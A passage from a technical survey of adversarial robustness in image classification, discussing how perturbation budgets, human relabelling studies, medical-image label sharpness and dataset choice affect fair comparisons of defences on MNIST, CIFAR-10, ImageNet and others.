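Intrinsic dimension may matter more for the amount of training data needed. The typical distance from a new image to the nearest of $N$ training images shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as many images. With the maximum-likelihood estimates of $d$, this is about 10,000 times as many on MNIST and 200 million times as many on CIFAR-10. These aren't realistic data requirements, because networks generalise much better than a nearest-neighbour search. But they suggest why more data would bring diminishing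 returns much sooner on photographs, if the estimates are right that CIFAR-10 is more complex than MNIST.

### Medical images

A small tumour can change the correct label of a scan while leaving almost every pixel the same. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, measure this with a quantity they call label sharpness:

$$\hat K = \max_{j,k}\frac{|y_j-y_k|}{\|x_j-x_k\|_2}$$

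The labels $y$ are 0 or 1, so the numerator is 1 for images with different labels and 0 otherwise. Label sharpness is therefore the inverse of class separation, the smallest ℓ2 distance between differently labelled images. Konz and Mazurowski estimate label sharpness from 1,000 images per dataset and find that it is typically about 0.00025 on medical datasets and 0.0001 on natural ones, which means class separation is typically about 2.5 times as large on natural datasets.

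Their comparison controls for more variables than most. They used seven sets of X-ray, CT and MRI scans along with ImageNet, CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST. They resized every image to 224×224, reduced every task to two classes and trained on 500 to 1,750 images. They used the same six networks, none of them adversarially trained, for every dataset.

FGSM typically raised the loss more on the medical datasets. The correlation between label sharpness and the rise in loss ranged from 0.37 to 0.70 across networks at 2/255, and was lower for every network at 8/255, ranging from 0.18 to 0.58. Konz and Mazurowski note that Ma and colleagues had also found medical images more susceptible to attack.

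Their theorem gives a lower bound on the average minimum adversarial distance that is inversely proportional to label sharpness. A low bound doesn't show that the distance is small, so the support for the link comes mainly from the correlations. With only eleven datasets, other differences between scans and photographs could produce similar correlations. Class separation also failed to predict the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Label sharpness may therefore matter more without adversarial training, or it may be partly a proxy for another property of medical images.

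If medical images need smaller budgets than natural images, the ImageNet budget of 4/255 could be too severe for comparing defences on them. *Influence of Control Parameters and the Size of Biomedical Image Datasets* (Kovalev and Voynov, 2019) can't settle this because it tested no natural images and no budget below 0.02, or about 5/255. It ran PGD on one network design, Inception-v3, with ten budgets from 0.02 to 0.20. The eight tasks used chest X-rays and microscope images of tissue, and included detecting tuberculosis and telling tumours from normal tissue.

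The attack success rate rose with the budget on seven of the eight tasks, more slowly for tissue images than for most X-rays. It fell on the eighth task, X-rays of the aorta, which can't happen with a perfect attack. Kovalev and Voynov suggest that the attack overshot because their step coefficient was fixed. With more iterations, success levelled off on six tasks and was still rising on the other two.

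The attack also succeeded much less often on images that the network had classified with more than 95% confidence. The paper suggests that such images lie deeper inside their class's region, but the attack's method may be partly responsible. The attack follows the gradient of the predicted probability $p$, which for two classes is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This product is 0.25 at 50% confidence, about 0.05 at 95% and about 0.01 at 99%. With a fixed coefficient, the attack therefore takes much smaller steps on images classified with high confidence and may run out of iterations before it causes an error.

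Finally, they retrained the network on increasingly large sets of breast tissue images and found no clear relationship between set size and attack success rate. This doesn't match the fall and rise that Sun and colleagues reported. But both studies used ordinary training, so neither contradicts the finding that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 benefits from more images.

### Properties that change together

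MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes and training sets of similar size, so neither property can explain why their budgets differ. The datasets differ in most other respects. CIFAR-10 images have four times as many values, are in colour, use the full range of shades, and show objects in many poses against varied backgrounds. Their intrinsic dimension is also twice as high by two of the three estimators. Comparing only these two datasets cannot show which of these properties accounts for the difference in robustness, because any of them would fit.

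Other pairs of datasets also differ in several ways at once. ImageNet has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10, 49 times the input dimension and more than 20 times as many training images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same format and total number of images, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many training images per class (500 instead of 5,000).

MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are better to compare because they have the same image size, number of classes and number of images. When Ding and colleagues trained and attacked networks on both in the same way, robust accuracy was 95.1% on MNIST and 65.3% on Fashion-MNIST. A gap of 30 points can therefore appear even when these three properties are the same.

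Fashion-MNIST differs from MNIST in both its shades of grey and its subject matter. Ding and colleagues separated these two differences by replacing each item of clothing with a black-and-white drawing of its edges. Accuracy without an attack fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, but robust accuracy rose from 65.3% to 86.6%, which closed about 70% of the gap with MNIST.

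## How large a perturbation may be before the right label changes

A network that treats each pixel of an MNIST digit as black or white can be unaffected by changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. People see those changes and may read the altered digit as a different one. Robust accuracy is calculated as if the correct label stays the same everywhere within the budget. If the correct label does change, a model that gives the same prediction as before is wrong, but the test counts it as right.

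### Three meanings of "small"

Papers that call a perturbation small may mean any of three things:

- Imperceptible: a person sees no difference between the two images.
- Label-preserving: a person gives both images the same label.
- Small in pixel distance: the perturbation is within ε in some norm.

A change can be imperceptible but large in pixel distance. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) had 42 people step through increasingly strong changes to three ImageNet photographs until they noticed a difference. When only the red value of one pixel changed, many people still saw no difference at a change of 128/255, which is 32 times ImageNet's usual ℓ∞ budget.

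Two changes with the same pixel distance can also affect the label differently. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible.

A visible change can preserve the correct label, as when noise covers a digit but leaves it readable. When people's answers define the correct label, an imperceptible change rarely alters it, because people have no reason to answer differently if they cannot see the change. A budget that keeps every change imperceptible is therefore stricter than one that only preserves labels.

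### Turning one digit into another

An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer but not a person's. Tramèr and colleagues looked for the reverse, changes that alter a person's answer but not the model's. Their ℓ∞ method doesn't use a model:

1. Take a test digit and choose another digit to turn it into. A 1, for example, always becomes a 7 or a 4.
2. Search the training images of the new digit for the closest match, allowing rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to six pixels, and some shearing and resizing.
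3. Move the pixels of the original towards the match, by at most ε each.

They altered 100 random test digits in this way at each budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. A digit counted as relabelled if at least 70% of people gave it the same new label.

| ℓ∞ budget | Relabelled, automated changes | Relabelled, changes by hand |
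|---|---|---|
| 0 (original digits) | 0% | – |
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

These rates limit how well a classifier that always agrees with people can score. Let $\mathcal{O}(x)$ be the label that people give to image $x$, with $\bot$ meaning that they can't read it. For an image with correct label $y$, the smallest change that gives it a new label is

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

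If $\varepsilon^*(x)$ is within the budget, a classifier that agrees with people must change its answer somewhere in the ball, and the test counts that as an error. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most the share of images for which $\varepsilon^*(x)$ exceeds the budget. Based on the hand-made changes, this limit is about 74% at a budget of 0.3 and 12% at 0.4. The true limits may be lower, since a more skilful editor could change the right label of more digits within the same budget.

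Robust networks score above these limits. Mądry and colleagues' network kept about 88% accuracy at 0.3, and Tramèr and colleagues trained one that kept 90% under PGD at 0.4. Both must label many altered digits differently from people. People relabelled only about 21 digits at 0.3, and on these Mądry's network never predicted the new label, while an undefended network predicted it 33% of the time. Thresholding would explain why Mądry's network never did, because it discards the grey strokes that changed people's minds.

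Even a correct proof of robustness doesn't solve this problem, because it guarantees that the network's answer stays the same, which is an error when the digit has changed. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% for perturbations of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at 0.4, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

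Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained at higher budgets agreed less often with people on the relabelled digits. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack improved agreement, but not to the undefended network's level.

### What lies between the images in a dataset

These results are consistent with MNIST's class separation of 0.737 in ℓ∞, more than twice the budget of 0.3, because that distance only describes images already in the dataset. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so the dataset has no faded 3 with a grey 5 drawn over it. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain such images. A network trained on MNIST is therefore not penalised for ignoring the grey strokes.

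The same gap appears when we count changed pixels. According to slides by Goodfellow in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), the closest two MNIST digits with different labels differ in 63 pixels, excluding 1s because many look like 7s. Tramèr and colleagues also made a version of their attack that changes as few pixels as possible. People relabelled 55 of its 100 digits, after an average change of 26 pixels. A budget below half the class separation can therefore still allow changes that alter the right label.

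### The same distance with different effects

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether pixel distance predicts what people see. They showed 399 people original images, adversarial images meant to look unchanged, or images altered to mislead both people and a network. The two kinds of altered image were equally far from the originals, except on MNIST, where the distances were nearly equal. The table shows how often people chose the correct label.

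| Dataset and size of change | Originals | Attack meant to look unchanged | Changes meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) made an early attempt at a human-based limit. It allows changes to 14.29% of an image's pixels and reports a study in which 349 people could still recognise most attacked digits. That limit is in question because Sharif and colleagues made MNIST digits almost impossible to label correctly by changing less than a third as many pixels, although they chose those pixels by hand.

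The CIFAR-10 results involve perturbations well above the usual budgets. An ℓ2 length of 6 is 12 times the usual 0.5, and an ℓ∞ change of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. The results therefore don't show that the usual budgets change labels. They are more relevant to training for larger budgets. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, for example, aimed for robustness at 32/255 on CIFAR-10, which Tramèr and colleagues think may already be excessive.

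### CIFAR-10 at its usual budget

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested people on images perturbed by up to 8/255. The team first trained a large network on 500 million mostly synthetic images. It kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, beating the previous record of 71.07%. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues had kept 45.8% under the weaker PGD attack.

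The network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images before or after the attack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions and then the originals, and GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of these four labellers gave the correct label, or if one person did so with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for example seeing a bird where the original showed a cat. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

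People would average 90.46% accuracy on the whole attacked test set if they were right about every image that the network got right. Bartoldson and colleagues treat this as an estimate of the human ceiling. But the attack causes only part of the 9.5-point shortfall from 100%. People were about 64% accurate on the 2,629 attacked images and somewhere between 85% and 89% accurate on the originals, so three or four points of the shortfall are ordinary mistakes on difficult images. Counting only the 727 invalid images as errors would give a ceiling of 92.7%.

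The researchers also fitted formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount and quality of its training data. One formula implies that accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited data of perfect quality. They see the match with human accuracy as support for both estimates. However, applying their conversion from loss to accuracy to their other formula gives about 87%. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the networks they trained.

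Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. Label changes therefore explain only a small part of the network's errors. The human estimate could be too high, because the attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might succeed on more images.

Perturbations may change the right label more often as networks become more robust. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that small perturbations made with robust networks could change what people saw in a picture, while those made with ordinary networks did not. It mainly tested ℓ2 perturbations on one network design. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives examples with a budget of 8/255. Its attack on a robust model turned a house into what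 both the model and most people called a road, and a sea into a mountain. The paper says such cases were not infrequent but doesn't estimate how common they are.

### What people notice in larger images

Most of the human evidence on ImageNet is about whether people notice a perturbation, not whether it changes the right label. In the study by Sen and colleagues, the median participant noticed an FGSM perturbation of the panda photograph when it changed each value by about 4/255, which is the usual budget on ImageNet. For the macaw photograph, the median participant noticed a PGD perturbation when its root-mean-square (RMS) size was about 2/255. Participants could go back to the original at any time, so they probably noticed fainter changes than they would have without it.

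The threshold at which people noticed a change also depended on its size and location. In the cat photograph, the median threshold was 35/255 for a block of 8×12 pixels and 12/255 for a block of 101×101 pixels. People noticed changes to 288 scattered red values at 62/255, but noticed the same number of changes around the cat's eyes at 37/255. Sen and colleagues conclude that no pixel norm matches human perception. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) likewise reports that the usual norms don't correlate with people's ratings of attacked images.

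Recent studies of other images suggest that perturbations become noticeable at around 8/255. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers saw original and altered photographs of faces side by side and said which one was altered or that the two were the same. They were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255 and 35.0% at 4/255, close to the one third expected from random guessing.

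People find it harder to tell that an image has been altered when they can't see the original beside it. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants who were looking for perturbations identified 42% of attacked images as altered at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. The type of attack also mattered. When participants had to pick the more heavily altered half of a set of images, all attacked at 16/255, they chose 84% of those from one attack and about 30% of those from another.

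Automatic measures don't settle the question either. One of them, LPIPS, compares the features a neural network computes from two images, and higher values mean a greater difference. *RAID* (2025) reports average values of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255, and does not call any of these perturbations imperceptible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports 0.067 at 8/255, slightly less than the 0.074 from cropping two pixels and resizing. But the German organisation appliedAI found that attacks on image classifiers can also distort LPIPS, and concluded that surveys of people are still necessary.

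Fewer results show whether perturbations change the right label for ImageNet images. Tramèr and colleagues cite an example in which a perturbation of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is another ImageNet class. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), people accepted 22.01% of the labels that networks gave to attacked photographs. The attack took at most ten steps of 0.001, so it probably didn't change what the photographs showed. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so the network's new label may have suited the original too. In such cases, the attack exposed a flaw in the test, which counts only one label as correct.

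### Setting budgets from human labels

If a test is meant to measure disagreement with people, it makes sense to base the budget on people's answers. Researchers could estimate $\varepsilon^*(x)$ for a sample of images from each dataset, decide what share of relabelled images they can tolerate, and use the largest budget that keeps relabelling within that share. At a 1% tolerance, the usual budgets on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 would be too large. People relabelled 26% of the hand-altered digits at 0.3, and about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images became invalid at 8/255.

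Human labels seem to justify a larger ℓ∞ budget on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. At 0.3, about a quarter of MNIST digits had a new label. A similar share of CIFAR-10 images would probably lose their labels somewhere between 8/255, where 7% were invalid, and 0.1, where people's accuracy fell from 91% to 36%. MNIST's budget would then be three to ten times CIFAR-10's, a range that includes the usual ratio of 9.6. This estimate is rough because the three studies altered images in different ways and defined a lost label differently.

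Basing budgets on visibility could reverse their order across datasets. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018) argues that people are more sensitive to changes on MNIST because its digits have large uniform backgrounds. A grey smudge on black is easy to see even when the digit stays readable. Before using human judgements to set a budget, researchers therefore have to decide whether changes must be invisible or must only leave the right label unchanged.

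Thresholds differ between images and classes, which is an objection to a single human-based budget. A 1 needs only a short extra stroke to become a 7, while other digits need larger changes. A small ℓ2 change can remove the right label from a photograph of a small object, because covering the object affects few pixels. A budget small enough to preserve the labels of such images would be needlessly strict for the rest. Sharif and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each image, but note that this might require human feedback on every one.

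A better measure of distance could help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. By their definition, a perfect measure places every image with the same label as $x$ closer to $x$ than any image with a different label. With such a measure, a classifier could label every image correctly by storing one example of each class and choosing the class of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier could be used to define such a measure by setting the distance to 0 between images with the same label and 1 between all others.

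Another objection is that real attackers may not care whether people notice their changes. If software acts on an image before anyone looks at it, the attacker can use obvious changes, including rotations and stickers that no small ε covers. Even a person who checks the image usually has no original to compare it with. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) describes a dispute over whether human perception belongs in the definition of an adversarial example. A budget based on human labels still gives a fair test of whether the model's answers are right, but it doesn't limit what these attackers can do.

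Human thresholds also depend on how long people view the images. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that perturbations made to fool networks could bias people towards the attacker's chosen class when they had little time to look. The evidence on labels comes from few people and few datasets. Forty people judged the MNIST digits, but only three judged the CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, and all three belonged to the team that had trained the network. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that the effect of invalid images on other benchmarks needs further study.

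## When a comparison of robustness is fair

Human labels can show that a budget is too large, but there are still many smaller budgets to choose from, and the choice can determine which model, defence or dataset looks more robust. The conditions that must be equal for a fair comparison depend on the claim being made.

| Comparison | What has to be equal |
|---|---|
| Two models on one dataset | Test images, norm, perturbation budget, the attacker's access, and how close the attack comes to convergence |
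| One defence on several datasets | The kind of baseline, the effort spent on tuning it, and the ratio of training budget to test budget |
| Two datasets with each other | Network design, training method, amount of training data, and the attacker's power in a unit that suits both |
| An average over datasets | The list of datasets and the budget on each of them, for every model in the comparison |

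If a comparison is between two training methods rather than two finished models, the networks should also have the same size, training data and training budget.

### Two models on one dataset

The choice of ε matters even on a single dataset. Risse and colleagues measured the robust error (the share of images a model gets wrong under attack) of five CIFAR-10 networks with the same small architecture.

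| Training method | Error at 1/255 | Error at 4/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Provable bound | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Wide margins with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Wide margins in ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 54% | 74% | 91% |

The provable-bound method minimises an upper limit on the loss anywhere in the ball. The margin methods push the boundaries between classes away from the training images.

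Adversarial training is the best of the four defences at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. At 8/255 it is only one point behind third place, nearly a tie, but 19 points behind the provable bound. All three budgets are common on CIFAR-10, so a paper that reported only one of them could honestly recommend either adversarial training or the provable bound, depending on the budget.

The table ranks particular networks, and their training methods may rank differently in other tests. When Dong and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, an adversarially trained network kept 48.3% accuracy and one trained with a provable bound kept 34.3%, which is the reverse of the order in the table. Their adversarially trained network was trained with a budget of 8/255, and the one with a provable bound was trained with 2/255. The table's network with wide margins and adversarial training was also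 trained with a budget of 2/255, so the last column tests it with attacks four times as large as those it was trained to resist.

### Why the curves can cross

A robustness curve shows the results at every budget. For a classifier $f$ and a random image $x$ with label $y$, the robust error at budget ε is

$$R(\varepsilon) = P\big(f(x') \neq y \text{ for some } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon\big)$$

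A model's robust error at budget ε is the share of images whose minimum adversarial distance is at most ε, counting images the model already gets wrong as having a distance of zero. When plotted against ε, this error may start to rise at a smaller ε for one model than for another.

Risse and colleagues prove that the ranking of two classifiers by robust error can reverse in almost any pattern as the budget changes. For any two finite lists of positive budgets with no budget in common, there is a data distribution and two classifiers, A and B, such that A has the lower robust error at every budget in the first list and B has the lower robust error at every budget in the second.

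In the proof, all the images lie on a number line, with one class on the left, the other on the right and a wide gap between them. A's boundary is at the left end of the gap and B's is at the right end, so both classify every image correctly without an attack. Small perturbations can fool A only on the left-hand class and B only on the right-hand class, so moving the images of one class changes only one model's curve.

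For example, 10% of the images might lie at a distance of 0.5 from model A's decision boundary, 20% at 1.5 from model B's, 20% at 2.5 from A's, and the rest far from both. At a budget of 1, A would have 10% error and B would have none. At a budget of 2, A would still have 10% error and B would have 20%. At a budget of 3, A would have 30% error and B would have 20%.

The theorem shows that reversals are possible on artificial data, but it gives little evidence of how often they occur. The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence that reversals matter in practice.

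Changing the norm can also create or remove a crossing between two classifiers' curves, even if both classifiers are linear. If the score is $w \cdot x + b$, the distance from an image to the boundary is $|w \cdot x + b|$ divided by the ℓ2 norm of the weights for an ℓ2 attack, or by their ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ attack. Switching norms therefore rescales the distances in each classifier's curve by a single factor that depends on its weights. For example, if one classifier uses a single MNIST pixel, another weights all 784 equally, and their ℓ2 curves are identical, then the second classifier's ℓ∞ distances are 1/28 of the first's.

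Risse and colleagues found that the robustness ranking of two CIFAR-10 networks reversed between an ℓ∞ budget and an ℓ2 budget. One network was trained for robustness at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, and the other had wide margins in ℓ∞ and ℓ1. The ℓ2-trained network was more robust at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 but less robust at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1.

Two methods' curves of accuracy against attack budget can cross without affecting a comparison at the budget of interest. Dong and colleagues compared standard adversarial training with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and found that TRADES had higher accuracy at a budget of 0.05 but lower accuracy at 0.15, so the curves cross somewhere between about 13/255 and 38/255. At the usual budget of 8/255, which is below that range, TRADES was better in this test, with 56.8% accuracy under an iterative attack compared with 48.3% for standard adversarial training.

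A full curve also shows when a model has been fitted to the budget used to test it. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for networks trained at a budget of 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and both curves changed slope at about 0.1. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundaries only just beyond that budget. If so, a score at exactly the training budget would make the model look more robust than it is.

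### The attack and the attacker's access

Dong and colleagues tested each network with many attacks, and the networks' ranking depends heavily on the attack used. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. ADP is a group of networks trained to make different mistakes, and RSE adds random noise inside a network and averages the results.

| Network | No attack | White-box, one step | White-box, iterative | Queries (NES) | Transfer, one step |
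|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.6% | 21.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 72.9% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 56.0% | 48.3% | 65.5% | 71.3% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 66.7% | 73.6% |
| ADP | 94.1% | 56.0% | 12.2% | 12.1% | 73.4% |
| RSE | 86.1% | 29.0% | 23.5% | 79.7% | 62.0% |

ADP ties with adversarial training under the one-step attack but falls 36 points behind under the iterative one. Using the same one-step attack with the same settings on both networks was unfair because the attack was much further from its best result on ADP than on the adversarially trained network.

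RSE is the most robust network against NES, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs. Dong and colleagues think the randomness in RSE's outputs makes those estimates unreliable. Another query attack, NATTACK, doesn't rely on estimated gradients and reduced both RSE and the adversarially trained network to 48.6% accuracy, so RSE's 14-point lead against NES came mostly from a weakness of NES.

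Even the choice of score can reverse a ranking. Under the transfer attack, the undefended network is slightly more accurate than the adversarially trained one, but it was also more accurate before the attack. The attack turned about 21% of the undefended network's correct answers into errors, compared with about 18% for the adversarially trained network. The undefended network therefore looks more robust by robust accuracy but less robust by attack success rate, so a fair report gives accuracy without an attack alongside either score.

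Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy against the number of iterations or queries. They consider a defence more resistant if its accuracy falls to zero after 100 iterations rather than 10. This difference matters mainly when the threat model limits the number of queries.

### Test sets with many hard-to-attack images

Two papers can use the same dataset, attack and budget but test on different images. ImageNet evaluations often use a subset to save time. *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* (Pestana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the choice of images can matter.

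Researchers downloaded about a million photographs from Flickr, using ImageNet's class names as keywords, and kept the 434,337 that three undefended networks all labelled correctly. They then attacked these images using PGD with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255. Only 15,554 images still got the right label from all three networks.

An undefended ResNet-50 had 99.8% accuracy under PGD at 0.01 on 5,000 of these survivors and 0.0% on a random ImageNet subset. This contrast follows from the selection itself, since ResNet-50 was one of the networks used to select the images with the same attack. VGG-16 is a fairer test because it was apparently not used in the selection. It had 54.1% accuracy on the survivors and less than 1% on random subsets. Some images therefore seem to be harder to attack on many networks, although such a selection also favours images that are easy to classify.

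The choice of images changed the apparent strength of a defence more than one might expect from the networks alone. With ResUpNet, a defence that tries to clean the image before classification, VGG-16 had an accuracy of 12.0% on a set of non-robust images and 69.2% on the surviving images, at the same budget of 0.01. A reader who didn't know that the images differed could mistake these for results from two different defences. The attacks appear not to have accounted for the cleaning step, so neither number is good evidence of robustness against an attacker who knows about it.

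Random selection avoids most of this problem. On three random subsets of 5,000 images, ResNet-50's accuracy without an attack stayed between 74.8% and 76.3%, and its accuracy under PGD never exceeded 0.1%. Small samples still add noise: with 1,000 random images and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points either way. Testing both models on the same images gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them.

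Pestana and colleagues propose scoring a test set by the share of images that survive a given attack. This score depends on the network as well as the images. At an attack budget of 0.02, the share for one set of survivors was 25% with VGG-16, 45% with ResNet-50 and 55% with DenseNet-121. A dataset therefore has no single difficulty value that researchers could correct for.

### One defence on several datasets

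A defence may rely on a property of one dataset that others lack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten ways of detecting adversarial images. Most methods that made attacks harder on MNIST helped much less on CIFAR-10, and the one that worked best on MNIST was ineffective on CIFAR-10. Pestana and colleagues mention a defence called JumpReLU that works on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. MNIST is an especially poor basis for general claims because a network can remove most perturbations by treating each pixel as black or white.

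To show that a defence generalises, a researcher needs to measure how much it improves on a baseline on each dataset. The budgets can differ between datasets, but each one has to allow an improvement to show. If the baseline still classifies 98% of images correctly under attack at the chosen budget, no defence can improve on it by more than two percentage points. If the budget is so large that every model scores zero, the results can't distinguish a useful defence from a useless one.

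The baseline also needs equally careful tuning on every dataset. If a method is tuned on CIFAR-10 but run with untested defaults on ImageNet, its advantage may seem to disappear only because it wasn't tuned on ImageNet. The ratio of training budget to test budget matters too, since training at 2/255 and testing at 8/255 is a different problem from training and testing at 4/255.

### Three rules for setting budgets across datasets

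Researchers who compare robustness scores across datasets can use the same ε for all of them, an ε suited to each one, or the ε at which a reference model reaches a chosen error rate on each.

Comparing robustness at equal ε assumes that ε measures the attacker's power in the same way on every dataset. This is most reasonable when the images have the same format, as in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, or when the same camera or upload system limits the attacker. It is harder to defend when image sizes differ, because perturbations with equal ℓ∞ budgets can then have very different ℓ2 lengths, and vice versa. Equal ε can also leave robust accuracy near its maximum on one dataset and near its minimum on another. With the budget of 0.3 used for MNIST, an attacker could change almost any CIFAR-10 image beyond recognition.

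Comparing robustness across datasets using dataset-specific budgets assumes that each budget is the same share of some relevant quantity, such as half the class separation or the change at which people start to label images differently. The conventional budgets are not matched relative to class separation, in the usual pixel units or by the share of images whose correct label changes. A researcher could choose new budgets that match on one of these measures, but would have to explain why that measure should be the basis for comparison.

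One way to match datasets is by a reference model's error, raising ε on each dataset until, say, half the images that a standard adversarially trained network gets right become errors. This keeps scores away from 0% and 100% on every dataset, so it suits a study of how much a new defence adds. It can't measure how difficult a dataset is, because the reference model scores the same on every dataset by design. The resulting ε values also depend on the choice of reference network and its training budget, as the different scores for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 suggest.

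These rules can disagree. Suppose a reference network and a new defence both have 100% accuracy without an attack, and have the following robust accuracy on datasets A and B.

| ℓ∞ budget | Reference on A | New defence on A | Reference on B | New defence on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 70% | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| 8/255 | 50% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

With an equal budget of 8/255, the new defence scores 60% on A and 45% on B, so A looks more robust. Suppose that half the class separation is 32/255 on A and 16/255 on B. If the budget is set to a quarter of this distance, it is 8/255 on A and 4/255 on B. The defence then scores 60% on A and 70% on B, so B looks more robust.

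Choosing each budget so that the reference network scores 50% also happens to give 8/255 on A and 4/255 on B. Scores of 60% and 70% then mean that the new defence improves on the reference network by 10 points on A and 20 on B. They don't mean that B is easier to defend, because the rule set a smaller budget on B to make up for the reference network's lower robustness there.

At 8/255 on both datasets, the defence adds 10 points on A and only 5 on B. At 4/255 on both, it adds 10 on A and 20 on B. So even with equal budgets, the choice of budget can reverse the conclusion about where the defence helps more.

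I would be wrong to call any one of these rankings the true one; they answer different questions.

Testing networks at the same ε shows which of them withstand the same change in pixel values. If ε is instead measured as a share of the separation between classes in each dataset, the comparison shows which networks come closer to the robustness that their dataset allows.

### Smaller budgets for harder datasets

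Domain adaptation trains a network on labelled images of one kind, such as drawings, so that it works on unlabelled images of another kind, such as photographs. *TAROT* (Yang, Lee and Kim, 2025) uses four collections of such images, with a smaller budget for the more difficult ones. The table compares the paper's method, also called TAROT, with pseudo-labelling, which trains on labels predicted by another network. The DomainNet figures are averages over its 20 tasks.

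| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | TAROT, no attack | TAROT, under attack | Pseudo-labelling, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 16/255 | 89.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Office-Home | 16/255 | 68.3% | 46.8% | 44.4% |
| VisDA2017 | 8/255 | 67.1% | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| DomainNet | 4/255 | 35.7% | 22.2% | 19.6% |

Each row is a fair comparison of the two methods, because both are tested with AutoAttack at the same budget. Comparing the size of TAROT's lead between rows is riskier. The lead is 2.7 points on DomainNet and 0.3 on Office-31, but Yang, Lee and Kim report that it grows with the budget, ε. The differences between rows therefore reflect both the dataset and ε.

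A comparison with unequal budgets can still support a conclusion when the networks attacked with the larger budget score higher. The Office-31 networks kept 83.3% accuracy at 16/255, so they would do at least as well at 4/255, where the DomainNet networks kept only 22.2%. If the Office-31 networks had scored lower, their larger budget could have been the reason, and the comparison would not have shown which networks were more robust.

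### Averages over many datasets

By contrast, research on CLIP usually applies the same ε to every dataset. CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions. It classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, so it can work on datasets it never trained on. TeCoA, an early defence, adversarially trains CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced FARE, which needs no labels. FARE trains the encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same features as the original CLIP gives the clean one.

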